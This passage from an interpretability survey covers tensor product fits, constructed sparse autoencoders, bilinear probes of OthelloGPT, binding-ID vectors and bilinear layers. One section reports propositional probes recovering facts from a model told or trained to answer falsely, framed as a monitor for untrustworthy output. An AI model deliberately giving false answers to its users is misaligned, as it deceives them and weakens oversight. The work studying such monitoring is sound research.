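which is linear in h and needs no further training. The first step is the delicate one. For the plain recurrent networks T has 4,096 entries and h only 256, so many different TPRs correspond to the same hidden state. Zhang and McCoy use a regularised inverse and tune its strength on 128 hidden states whose pairs they know.

The constructed probes were almost as accurate as trained ones in most cases. For ModernBERT, they identified the subject 90% of the time, compared with 99% for a trained probe, and the object 92% of the time, compared with 96%. On the GRU that reversed sequences, both kinds of probe identified the first symbol less than 60% of the time, even though the GRU's own decoder recovered it almost perfectly from the fitted vectors. The decoder is nonlinear and can use information that a linear probe misses.

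Zhang and McCoy construct an SAE by keeping the score for each filler in each role as a separate latent. The latent for filler f in role j has the encoder direction (W⁺)ᵀ(uⱼ ⊗ f), followed by a ReLU, and the decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder matrix. With 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, this makes 159 latents. They compared this SAE with two trained ones, an ordinary top-k SAE with 1,024 to 4,096 latents and a supervised SAE whose 159 latents had the same labelled pairs as targets. Besides R², they measured quality, the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence that contains its pair than on one that doesn't, which is 50% by chance. Each cell below gives R² and then quality.

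| Model | Top-k SAE | Supervised SAE | Constructed SAE | R² of the TPR itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980, 72.52% | 0.968, 99.99% | 0.929, 99.77% | 0.940 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989, 92.63% | 0.987, 97.26% | 0.968, 99.98% | 0.916 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979, 80.84% | 0.965, 99.40% | 0.916, 99.53% | 0.900 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971, 94.11% | 0.998, 99.78% | 0.993, 94.92% | 0.705 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984, 93.97% | 0.989, 99.85% | 0.982, 99.32% | 0.644 |
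| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990, 97.94% | 0.991, 99.45% | 0.985, 99.92% | 0.742 |

The supervised SAE is the fair comparison for the constructed SAE, since both depend on labels, which the constructed SAE uses through the fit. The two have similar quality except on Qwen3-8B.

The reconstruction scores are less informative. For the language models, the constructed SAE has an R² of at least 0.98, although the TPR it is built from reaches only 0.64 to 0.74. This is possible because the SAE receives the real hidden state and its latents can take any positive value, whereas the TPR receives only three labels. Apart from the ReLU, encoding and then decoding projects the hidden state onto a space of up to 159 dimensions, which preserves any variation in that space, whether or not it is related to roles and fillers. A comparison with 159 other directions would show how much of the score is due to the TPR.

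### Editing hidden states

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Zhang and McCoy give the model a sentence saying that the actor will see the student and have it complete the passive version, so the right answer is "actor". They copy in hidden states from a run on the same prompt with "linguist" as the subject, one layer and token at a time, and record how far the answer shifts to "linguist". They then repeat the experiment with hidden states computed from the TPR, which predicts that the hidden states in the two runs differ by W vec((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject).

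The two sets of scores are almost identical. Their correlation is 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.99991 for GPT-OSS-20B, with mean absolute differences between 0.0005 and 0.0014.

This result is hard to interpret because the experiment has no control. The computed hidden state is a real one plus a predicted difference, so the strength of the evidence depends on which run the real one came from. The formula in the paper starts from the "linguist" run, whose hidden states are the ones ordinary patching copies in. If the experiment did the same, a predicted difference of zero would reproduce ordinary patching exactly, and a correlation near 1 would be little evidence for the TPR. If it started from the "actor" run, a difference of zero would change nothing, and the match would be real evidence. Repeating the comparison with a zero difference and with the difference for a wrong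 noun would settle the matter. The agreement is also suspiciously good for TPRs that, in the final layer, miss a quarter to a third of the variation.

McCoy and colleagues provide better evidence that such edits work. In GPT-OSS, they subtract the fitted vector for one role–filler pair, add the vector for another, and check whether the model answers as if the input had changed. For example, after an edit that moves "polite" from the object to the subject, the model should treat "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90%. Edits to a word's identity worked almost as well when confined to that word's own token. Edits to its role did much worse unless they also changed the hidden states of later tokens, so information about structure seems to be spread over several hidden states.

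These experiments include a control for word order. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change is different. If the edits only altered word order, the vector computed for one sentence would work on the other. Edits on the matching sentence succeeded at least 94% of the time. Of the 16 mismatched combinations, 12 succeeded at most 7% of the time. The other four, all in sentences with relative clauses, succeeded between 38% and 61% of the time.

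### A good fit without shared fillers

None of this shows that the network uses the same vector for "actor" as a subject and as an object. The sentence TPRs have 82 fillers and three roles, while the filler vectors have 128 or 256 dimensions and the role vectors have four. As with the Othello board, this is enough for each filler and role to have its own axis, so W can map each of the 159 pairs to an unrelated vector. The same is true of the digit experiments, where filler and role vectors both have 64 dimensions.

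A high R² then means only that the hidden state is close to a sum of separate contributions from the subject, verb and object. This is still a substantive finding, since a network could have encoded each combination of subject and object in its own way. However, the results from analogies, probes, SAEs and edits all follow from additivity alone. Zhang and McCoy suggest that their constructed probes point to shared fillers, because the probes for all roles use the same matrix F. But if each filler has its own axis, F only labels the fillers, and the probes for different roles have nothing in common.

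McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network built to lack any sharing. Its encoder gave each letter–position pair a separate random vector and summed these vectors, and they trained only the decoder. A TPR fitted this network about as well as it fitted one whose encoder was a TPR. On pairs left out of the fit, the TPR generalised for the network with the TPR encoder but failed completely for the one with random vectors.

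Filler and role vectors with fewer dimensions would rule out the free-vector solution, but they might also have too few to describe the network. McCoy and colleagues instead penalise each dimension that the model uses. For each dimension, they treat the values of all the fillers (or all the roles) as a vector and take its norm. The penalty is the sum of these norms. It drives whole dimensions to zero, which forces filler–role pairs to share the remaining ones.

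### Held-out pairs

Zhang and McCoy test for sharing in an exploratory experiment. In the digit tasks, they withhold one symbol at each of the six positions from the data used to fit the TPR, so that symbol 7, for instance, never appears second. The recurrent networks are unchanged and were trained on all the symbol–position pairs. The test set consists of 5,000 sequences, each with at least one withheld pair.

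Average substitution accuracy on these sequences was 94%, with an R² of 0.93. The plain recurrent networks stayed at 100% on both tasks. The LSTMs reached 96% for copying and 95% for reversing, and the GRUs reached 82% and 91%. On sequences without withheld pairs, all six scored at least 99.9%.

For the sentences they withhold seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position. They fit the TPR to 19,600 sentences and test it on 5,145 that contain a withheld pair:

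| Model | R², familiar pairs | R², at least one withheld pair |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.988 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.962 | 0.935 |

The losses are small, which is the paper's best evidence for a factored code. However, this evidence covers only the embedding models, and there is no free-vector model for comparison. A free-vector model would still predict the verb and the familiar noun correctly, so its R² could be well above zero.

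McCoy and colleagues use a deliberately strict chance baseline. If n pairs in a sequence are new, a model that can identify the n leftover symbols but not their positions would place them all correctly with probability 1/n!, which is 1 when n is 1. If the withheld-pair sequences of Zhang and McCoy are otherwise random, about 88% of them have exactly one new pair, so their digit accuracies don't beat this baseline. The baseline is probably too strict, given the complete failure on the network with random pair vectors, but sequences with several new pairs are a more convincing test.

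McCoy and colleagues ran that test on several language models, with and without the penalty on dimensions. The accuracies below come from the withheld pairs they used to set its strength:

| Hidden states | New pairs per example | Without penalty | With best penalty | Strict baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b, full stop | 5 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, full stop | 5 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
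| OLMo-2-13B, full stop | 5 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS, code | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS, three grammar tasks | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

On a separate set of withheld pairs, the full-stop results were again well above the baseline in all seven language models, apart from some first layers. So were the GPT-OSS results, except for arithmetic. The zeros in the first three rows result from the free-vector problem. Without the penalty, the fit learned nothing that applied to new pairs. With the penalty, it found considerable shared structure in the same hidden states. A failure on held-out pairs may therefore come from the fitted model rather than the network.

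These experiments use fixed templates, even more restricted than those in the main fits, so withholding a word from a grammatical role also withholds it from one position in the sentence. Even a successful result therefore doesn't show whether the network shares fillers across roles or across positions. It also doesn't single out the TPR among vector symbolic architectures, since the major ones are all special cases of a TPR followed by a linear map.

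No pairs were withheld from the language models' training, so the tests concern how the models represent combinations they may have seen many times. Networks often do badly on new combinations. In one earlier study, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a factored code only for the pairs in its training data, with no way to extend it to others.

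## Bilinear probes that read out bound pairs

Unlike a fitted TPR, a bilinear probe takes hidden states as input and scores the possible pairs. Researchers have used such probes to read the whole board from one hidden state of OthelloGPT, and to match names to countries in a language model when each name and country has its own token.

### A factored probe for the Othello board

An ordinary linear probe for OthelloGPT scores colour c on square s as the dot product of the hidden state h with a vector w_sc, where "colour" means empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's piece. The probe doesn't require the vector for "my piece on D3" to be related to the one for "my piece on D4".

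Lee and colleagues replace these vectors with a vector r_s for each square, a vector f_c for each colour and a linear map M, which turns the hidden state into a binding matrix B. The score is

score(s, c) = r_sᵀBf_c, where B = M(h)

A softmax turns the three scores for a square into probabilities, and training adjusts r, f and M together to make the correct colour likely. Since B is linear in h, the score can also be written as

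score(s, c) = h · Mᵀvec(r_s ⊗ f_c)

The 192 directions therefore all come from the same r, f and M.

With 52 dimensions for the squares and 2 for the colours, the probe reached 99% accuracy on the seventh of OthelloGPT's eight layers, the same as the linear probes. It has 56,582 parameters, while the linear probes have 98,304 in total.

Most of this saving is possible without sharing. Adding the same number to all three scores for a square leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only two differences between scores matter, and two dimensions are enough for three colours. The linear probes could also use just two directions per square, which would take 65,536 parameters.

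The colour vectors don't constrain the probe either. A linear map and a shift can turn any triangle in the plane into any other. M can absorb the map, and the shift doesn't change the softmax output. The only real restriction is that the 64 square vectors must fit into 52 dimensions. At least 12 independent weighted sums of the square vectors are therefore zero, and the same weighted sums of the probe directions are also zero for every colour.

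With 64 dimensions this restriction disappears. Each square can have its own axis, so r_sᵀB is one row of B and the bilinear probe is equivalent to the set of linear probes. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by computing the directions from a trained 64-dimensional probe, which almost perfectly matched those of separately trained linear probes. With 56 dimensions the match was looser but still close. A variant with separate vectors for the board's rows and columns has the same freedom when each vector has eight dimensions, because 8 × 8 = 64.

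### Does the factored form describe OthelloGPT?

Lee and colleagues tested whether the 52-dimensional bilinear probe works only because the linear probes' weights are close to low-rank, in which case any compression would work. They used a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the closest approximation to a matrix at a chosen rank. At rank 80, with about as many parameters as the bilinear probe, accuracy was only 85%. Reaching 99% required rank 120, with 50% more parameters.

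The comparison is a little unfair to the SVD. The bilinear probe can use up to 52 × 2 = 104 independent directions, while an SVD of equal size can use only 80. The bilinear probe was also trained to predict the board, whereas truncating the SVD minimises the error in the weights. A low-rank probe trained on the same task would be a better baseline.

One of the paper's controls is a stronger reason for caution. Lee and colleagues gave every square–colour pair an unrelated random vector, encoded each board as the sum of its 64 vectors and trained a bilinear probe on these sums, presumably with the same 52 dimensions. The probe also reached 99% accuracy, even though this code has no shared parts to find. This is plausible because 64 vectors can fit into 52 dimensions with a typical cosine similarity of only 0.06 between them, and a classifier can tolerate some interference. High accuracy from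 a compressed probe therefore doesn't show that the network's code is factored.

The layout of the square vectors is better evidence. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were adjacent to it on the board. Lee and colleagues also predicted the cosine similarity of every two squares from the number of rows and columns between them:

| Probe trained on | R² of the prediction |
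|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's hidden states | 0.54 |
| Random vectors for each pair, boards from real games | 0.24 |
| Boards with every square's colour chosen at random | 0.03 |

The middle row suggests that some of the geometry comes from the game, presumably because nearby squares tend to have related contents. The rest seems to come from OthelloGPT. The probe's predictions don't determine these similarities, but this is also true of the controls, which still score lower. These results don't establish whether the factorisation was needed to find the geometry, since the ordinary linear directions for neighbouring squares may also resemble one another.

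Lee and colleagues also edited OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board. To change a square's colour, they computed r_s ⊗ (f_new − f_old), mapped it back to the hidden state with a pseudoinverse of M and added the result at every layer. They then compared the moves that OthelloGPT predicted to be legal with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 test positions, the number of errors was close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. Edits with the linear probes worked just as well, so although the experiment shows that OthelloGPT uses these directions, it can't show that the network assembles them from squares and colours. The experimenters also tried a range of edit strengths for each position, which helped the edits succeed.

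Lee and colleagues claim that a set of linear directions can have a shared structure that separate probes don't reveal. To find it, they had to know in advance that the board consists of squares and colours. The multiplication happens in the probe, and they do not claim that OthelloGPT itself computes tensor products or keeps squares and colours in separate subspaces.

### Tags that link two tokens

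Suppose a language model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Each name and country has its own hidden states, but the model still has to record that Alice goes with France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it adds a matching tag to both tokens:

hidden state at the k-th name = (vector for the name) + bₖ

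hidden state at the k-th country = (vector for the country) + cₖ

They call bₖ and cₖ binding ID vectors. When asked where Bob lives, the model would find Bob's binding ID vector and look for the country with the corresponding vector.

To test this on LLaMA-30B, they averaged the difference between second names and first names over 500 contexts, which should cancel the names and leave b₂ − b₁. Adding this vector to the first name and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags. The same procedure works for countries. The model's accuracy, judged by the original text, changed as predicted:

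| Tags exchanged | Asked about the first name | Asked about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The tags also seem to be distinct from the tokens' positions. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position encoding as if the two names had swapped places, the answers barely changed.

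These tags are ID vectors of the kind that Wattenberg and Viégas worried an SAE would miss, but they are more regular than the worst case, in which a tag is random in every sentence and would have averaged out over 500 contexts. Tags also transfer between tasks. On a task with three people and three countries, where chance accuracy is 0.33, tags estimated from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88. Tags estimated from sentences about people's favourite foods gave 0.80, and tags from sentences about coloured shapes gave 0.71.

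The mechanism appeared in all the sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models that Feng and Steinhardt studied, and the exchanges became more reliable as the models got larger. However, in a multiple-choice task, the model Tulu-13B stored the letter and text of an answer together at the same tokens, with no sign of a separate tag.

### A similarity between tokens from second derivatives

Each hidden state in this account is a sum, so multiplication occurs only when two tags are compared. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) looked for a matrix H that makes this comparison, with bⱼᵀHcₖ large only when j = k. If the vectors for names and countries also don't affect the result, H can be applied directly to whole hidden states.

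One could fit H to labelled pairs of tokens, but it would then cover only the tags that occur in the training data. Feng and colleagues instead derived it from the behaviour of the model, Tulu-2-13B:

1. Take a context such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." Move the tags of the two names to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and gives each country a probability of about 0.5.
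2. Add a vector x to Alice's hidden states and subtract it from Bob's. Add a vector y to those of Laos and subtract it from those of Peru.
3. Ask where each person lives. The average probability of the correct answer is the binding strength F(x, y).
4. Compute H as the mixed second derivative of F, once with respect to x and once with respect to y, at x = y = 0.

The mixed derivative is the right quantity because neither change is enough by itself. If only the names receive new tags, the countries remain indistinguishable and the model still has to guess. F rises above 0.5 only when x and y match, and for small changes the increase is proportional to xᵀHy. (Hessians taken between dictionary features use the same derivative to look for conjunctions.)

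An SVD, H = USVᵀ, then ranks the directions by their influence. Although H came from contexts with two people, the top 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the bindings of any two names in contexts with three. A subspace that Feng and colleagues found by gradient descent, also on two-person contexts, could not swap the bindings of the second and third names.

For two hidden states p and q from layer 15, the similarity score is

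d(p, q) = pᵀUS²Uᵀq

with U and S cut down to those 50 dimensions. Unlike the Othello score, this one multiplies two activations. It uses U on both sides because Feng and colleagues think that a name and its country have the same tag at this layer. That makes the form symmetric, so it can't record which token is the name and which is the country.

### From similarities to propositions

Ordinary linear probes supply that missing information by classifying each token as a particular name, country, food or occupation, or as none of these. For each country, food or occupation the probes detect, the algorithm picks the name with the highest similarity and outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

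The category of the attribute determines the relation, so a country always means "lives in" and a food always means "likes to eat". The method therefore recovers which attribute belongs to which person, but it doesn't read roles from the hidden states. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns belong to the same category, and a symmetric score would not show which one is the subject.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on templated English sentences about two people, with six propositions in each text. They tested the probes on similar sentences, on short stories containing the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact. Each cell gives the share of texts for which the output contained exactly the six correct propositions, followed by the average overlap. Overlap is the number of propositions in both the output and the truth, divided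 by the number in at least one of them.

| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40, 0.78 | 0.26, 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.07, 0.49 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.04, 0.48 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.09, 0.68 |

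Many of the mistakes come from reading the content, not from the binding. The probes for names, foods, countries and occupations found the correct set of values in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the stories. If those errors were independent, only 68% of the stories would be completely right even with perfect binding, compared with the 55% observed.

The matrix H is important. When Feng and colleagues replaced its subspace with a random one, or with one found by gradient descent, almost no text was decoded completely correctly and the overlap fell to between 0.29 and 0.39, close to the 0.33 that assigning every attribute to the same person would score.

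The researchers were most interested in the last three rows of the table, because the probes kept working when the model's answers were wrong. They suggest that such probes could be used to monitor a model whose output can't be trusted. The instruction to answer the opposite is a weak test of this, since a model needs the right answer to reverse it. The model trained to answer wrongly is a more relevant test, and the probes recovered most of its propositions but rarely all six.

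The similarity score is also less reliable outside simple contexts. With three people, it did not clearly separate the second from the third. When a text introduced Alice and Bob but gave Bob's country first, the probes matched both countries to the right person only 44% of the time. Random pairing would give 25%, and pairing purely by order would give 0%, so the subspace seems to contain a mixture of order and meaning. Most failures assigned both countries to the same person, and requiring a different person for each raised accuracy to 76%.

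### How models retrieve bound entities

Work since 2025 supports the idea of tags and describes them more specifically. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), the tag is an ordering ID, which marks a character or object as the first or second of its kind. The model stores one copy of the ID beside the information to be retrieved and another at the later token where that information is used. When the two copies match, an attention head fetches the information. This would explain why Feng and colleagues' subspace is sensitive to order.

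Order alone stops working when the list gets long. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models up to 20 groups, as in "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie", and asked what one of the people loves. They copied the final token's hidden state from a run on one list into a run on another, with the lists arranged so that three possible mechanisms would produce different answers:

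- The positional mechanism looks up the group by its place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the word in the question, such as "Ann", and returns what is bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token. It is needed when the answer comes before the word in the question, as in "Who loves pie?", because a token can't receive information from later ones.

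In Gemma-2-2B, position determined the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers for the middle groups. In the middle, the positional signal spread over neighbouring groups, and the other two mechanisms compensated. A weighted sum of all three signals predicted the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Exact position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

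A bilinear probe whose matrix is derived from two-pair contexts may therefore capture only part of what a model uses. The lexical mechanism also complicates the additive account, because it requires the token "ale" to contain information about Ann herself, not just a tag it shares with her.

Propositional probes infer the relation from the attribute's category, but another extension reads it from the hidden state. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each person has several attributes, such as a city of birth and a city of residence. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they could decode from the hidden state at each attribute which entity it belonged to and which relation it stood in, with entities and relations each numbered by order of introduction. Plotted along the two best directions, the attributes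 formed a grid. Shifting a hidden state along the relation axis raised the score of the answer for the next relation and lowered the score of the original answer. This comes closer to a role–filler code, although the grid's separate axes look more like a sum of two tags than a product.

A linear probe can be enough to read out a bound pair once the model has received a question. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models lists of eight pairs and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the question. When the models answered wrongly, the probes found the right answer about 32% of the time, averaged over the 14 models with enough errors to measure. Guessing among the eight listed answers would give 12.5%. Moving the hidden state towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. This agrees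 with the finding that a model can hold a correct binding and still answer wrongly. No bilinear form is necessary, presumably because the model's attention has already compared the tags and brought the answer to the final token. However, the linear probe reads only the queried pair, while a propositional probe lists every pair without needing a question.

Bindings can also change within a text, for example when someone moves an object from one box to another. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small set of attention heads that pass on the updated binding when a question calls for it. In Gemma models, the binding information appears in both the query and the key, the two vectors that an attention head compares, while in Llama models it is mainly in the key. Where to look for a bilinear match may therefore differ between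 model families.

Language models also seem to differ from OthelloGPT in where they keep the state of the world. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probing Llama-3.1-70B for the contents of several boxes after a series of changes. The hidden state at the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. OthelloGPT has to predict a legal move after every token, and legality can depend on any part of the board, so it helps to keep all 64 squares in one vector. A language model can leave facts at the tokens where they appeared and retrieve one when a question requires it.

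## How a bilinear layer combines pairs of inputs

A bilinear layer multiplies features inside the network itself, whereas a bilinear probe is a tool that researchers attach to a finished network. Multiplication is the layer's only nonlinear step, so the weights specify exactly how much each pair of inputs adds to each output. Researchers can therefore study these combinations without running the network on any data.

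### From a gated layer to a tensor

Between its attention layers, a transformer has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the hidden state at each token separately. In a classic MLP, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Most current language models use a gated linear unit instead, which computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function σ to one of them and multiplies the results:

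g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Another matrix, P, then maps g(x) to the layer's output. Removing σ gives a bilinear layer:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Hidden unit a now simply multiplies two weighted sums, and expanding the brackets gives

g(x)ₐ = (Σᵢ wₐᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ vₐⱼxⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ wₐᵢvₐⱼxᵢxⱼ

The coefficients bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ form the bilinear tensor, a three-way array with one index for the unit and two for the inputs. Fixing the unit index a gives that unit's interaction matrix.

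Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, derived this tensor and proposed bilinear layers as an architecture that would be easier to interpret. The note has no experiments, and its main argument is about how features combine. If the input is a sum of feature vectors f₁, f₂, … with strengths a₁, a₂, …, then

g(x) = Σₖₗ aₖaₗ (Wfₖ) ⊙ (Vfₗ)

A bilinear layer's output is a sum of contributions, one from each pair of active features. The weight on the product x₁x₂ is the same whatever the value of a third feature x₃. ReLU layers have no such breakdown, because x₃ can change how x₁ and x₂ combine. For example, when the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) computes x₁ AND x₂ if x₃ is 0, but x₁ + x₂ if x₃ is 1.

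Sharkey hoped that researchers could explain a huge number of output features by understanding a smaller set of input features and how the layer combines them. An unsigned note, *Computing ANDs in bilinear layers*, estimates how well a layer could keep many conjunctions apart. If every feature is 0 or 1, the product aₖaₗ is 1 only when both features are on, and each pair has its own output vector. Even random weights make these vectors nearly orthogonal when the output has many dimensions. With five active features and 1,000 dimensions, a dot product recovers one pair's value with an error of about 0.16. A single layer could therefore compute many conjunctions in superposition, although a calculation with random weights can't show that trained layers do.

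Bilinear layers perform slightly worse than the best gated ones. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models on simple children's stories and compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, the gated layer in many current models. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU. When the models trained for equal time, the difference shrank to 0.001.

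The larger obstacle is that few existing models have bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed language models still use gated layers with a nonlinearity, and concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Pearce and colleagues converted a pretrained 1.1-billion-parameter model by gradually removing σ during further training, with only a small increase in loss. *Weight-Based Interpretability with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* proposes a different gate, designed to keep the weights interpretable without the drop in performance.

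### The interaction matrix of an output direction

A single hidden unit is seldom of interest by itself. More often the question is what drives a particular output, such as the score for the digit 5. Let u be the direction in the layer's output whose dot product with the output gives that score. Once P is multiplied into the tensor, so that a counts outputs instead of hidden units, the interaction matrix for u is the weighted sum

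Q = Σₐ uₐBₐ

where Bₐ is the interaction matrix of output a. The score is xᵀQx. Only the symmetric part of Q affects this number, so Q can be treated as symmetric.

A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, directions that the matrix stretches or flips without turning, and they can be chosen orthogonal and of length 1. Calling them v₁, v₂, … (they are unrelated to the rows of V) and the stretching factors, or eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂, …, we have

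Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)²

The second line has no terms that multiply the input's components along different eigenvectors. Each term is the square of the input's component along one eigenvector, multiplied by λᵢ, so the sign of λᵢ determines whether the term raises or lowers the score. The sum equals the layer's output along u. Keeping only the terms with the largest |λᵢ| gives the closest approximation to Q with that number of terms.

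Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) introduced this analysis for bilinear layers in a workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, and the larger study by Pearce and colleagues extended it. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) adapted it to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Neuroscientists analyse visual neurons in the same way, by fitting a quadratic model to each neuron's responses. In *Cross-orientation suppression in visual area V2*, neurons had an average of 7.6 excitatory eigenvectors (with positive eigenvalues) and 5.8 suppressive ones (with negative eigenvalues).

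### The eigenvectors of a product

Consider a layer with two inputs and one hidden unit, whose weights are (1, 0) in W and (0, 1) in V. It computes x₁x₂. The symmetric interaction matrix Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), so its only nonzero entries are the ones linking x₁ to x₂. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The decomposition is therefore

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

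| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sum direction | Difference direction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The layer only multiplies x₁ and x₂, and its eigendecomposition represents this conjunction as two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have opposite signs. Neither eigenvector is x₁ or x₂ alone, and their contributions cancel when only one feature is present. Dropping the negative term leaves ¼(x₁ + x₂)², which is nonzero when either feature is present alone.

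The same thing happens with feature vectors f₁ and f₂ of length 1 in any number of dimensions. The eigenvectors of the product (f₁ · x)(f₂ · x) point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. If c is the cosine similarity of the two features, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and −(1 − c)/2, respectively. The more alike the features are, the more the product depends on the sum direction.

A single hidden unit can compute (red − blue) × (square − circle), the expression that separated the swapped scenes earlier. Its positive eigenvector points along red + square − blue − circle, and its negative eigenvector along red + circle − blue − square, so each matches one of the two possible pairings. But the unit still needs tagged inputs.

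### When no output direction is given, and when there are biases

A layer in the middle of a network may have no obvious output direction to start from. Sharkey suggested a higher-order singular value decomposition, which finds important directions from the tensor itself. Pearce and colleagues use a simple version. They flatten each output's interaction matrix into one long row and stack the rows, giving a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. An ordinary singular value decomposition then gives

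B = Σᵢ σᵢ u⁽ⁱ⁾ ⊗ Q⁽ⁱ⁾

Each term has an output direction u⁽ⁱ⁾, an interaction matrix Q⁽ⁱ⁾ that drives it, and a number σᵢ that measures the term's importance. Each Q⁽ⁱ⁾ has its own eigenvectors, as before. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the most important direction roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, especially 5. The second most important direction depended on the orientation of the top stroke. Pearce and colleagues didn't find these directions much easier to interpret than the digits themselves, but they expect the method to be more useful when there are many more outputs.

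Biases, the constants that most layers add to their weighted sums, require a small change. Without them, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x, and doubling the input quadruples the output. It has no way to respond to a feature in simple proportion to its strength. With biases b and c, the layer computes

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c

With biases b and c, a bilinear layer's output has quadratic, linear and constant parts. All three fit into one interaction matrix if a 1 is appended to x, and b and c are appended to W and V as extra columns. The interaction matrix then gains a row and a column that hold the linear effects, and the entry where they meet holds the constant. Most of the networks that Pearce and colleagues trained have no biases, because leaving them out did not hurt performance.

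### Eigenvectors of digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues tried the method on small greyscale images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). Their network maps 784 pixels to 512 dimensions, applies one bilinear layer and computes a score for each of ten classes. For each class, they set u to the direction that computes its score, then mapped the eigenvectors back to pixels, so each became an image with positive and negative regions. An input activates an eigenvector strongly if it overlaps with the positive regions or the negative ones, but not if it overlaps equally with both, because the two contributions cancel before squaring.

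Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors responded to signs of other digits, such as an upward curve in the top right. The largest negative eigenvalue, −0.18, was bigger in magnitude than the largest positive one, 0.14, so evidence against a digit mattered too. The network recognised one badly drawn 5 mainly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the scores for 6 and 8 much more than the score for 5. For clothing, the main eigenvectors picked out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

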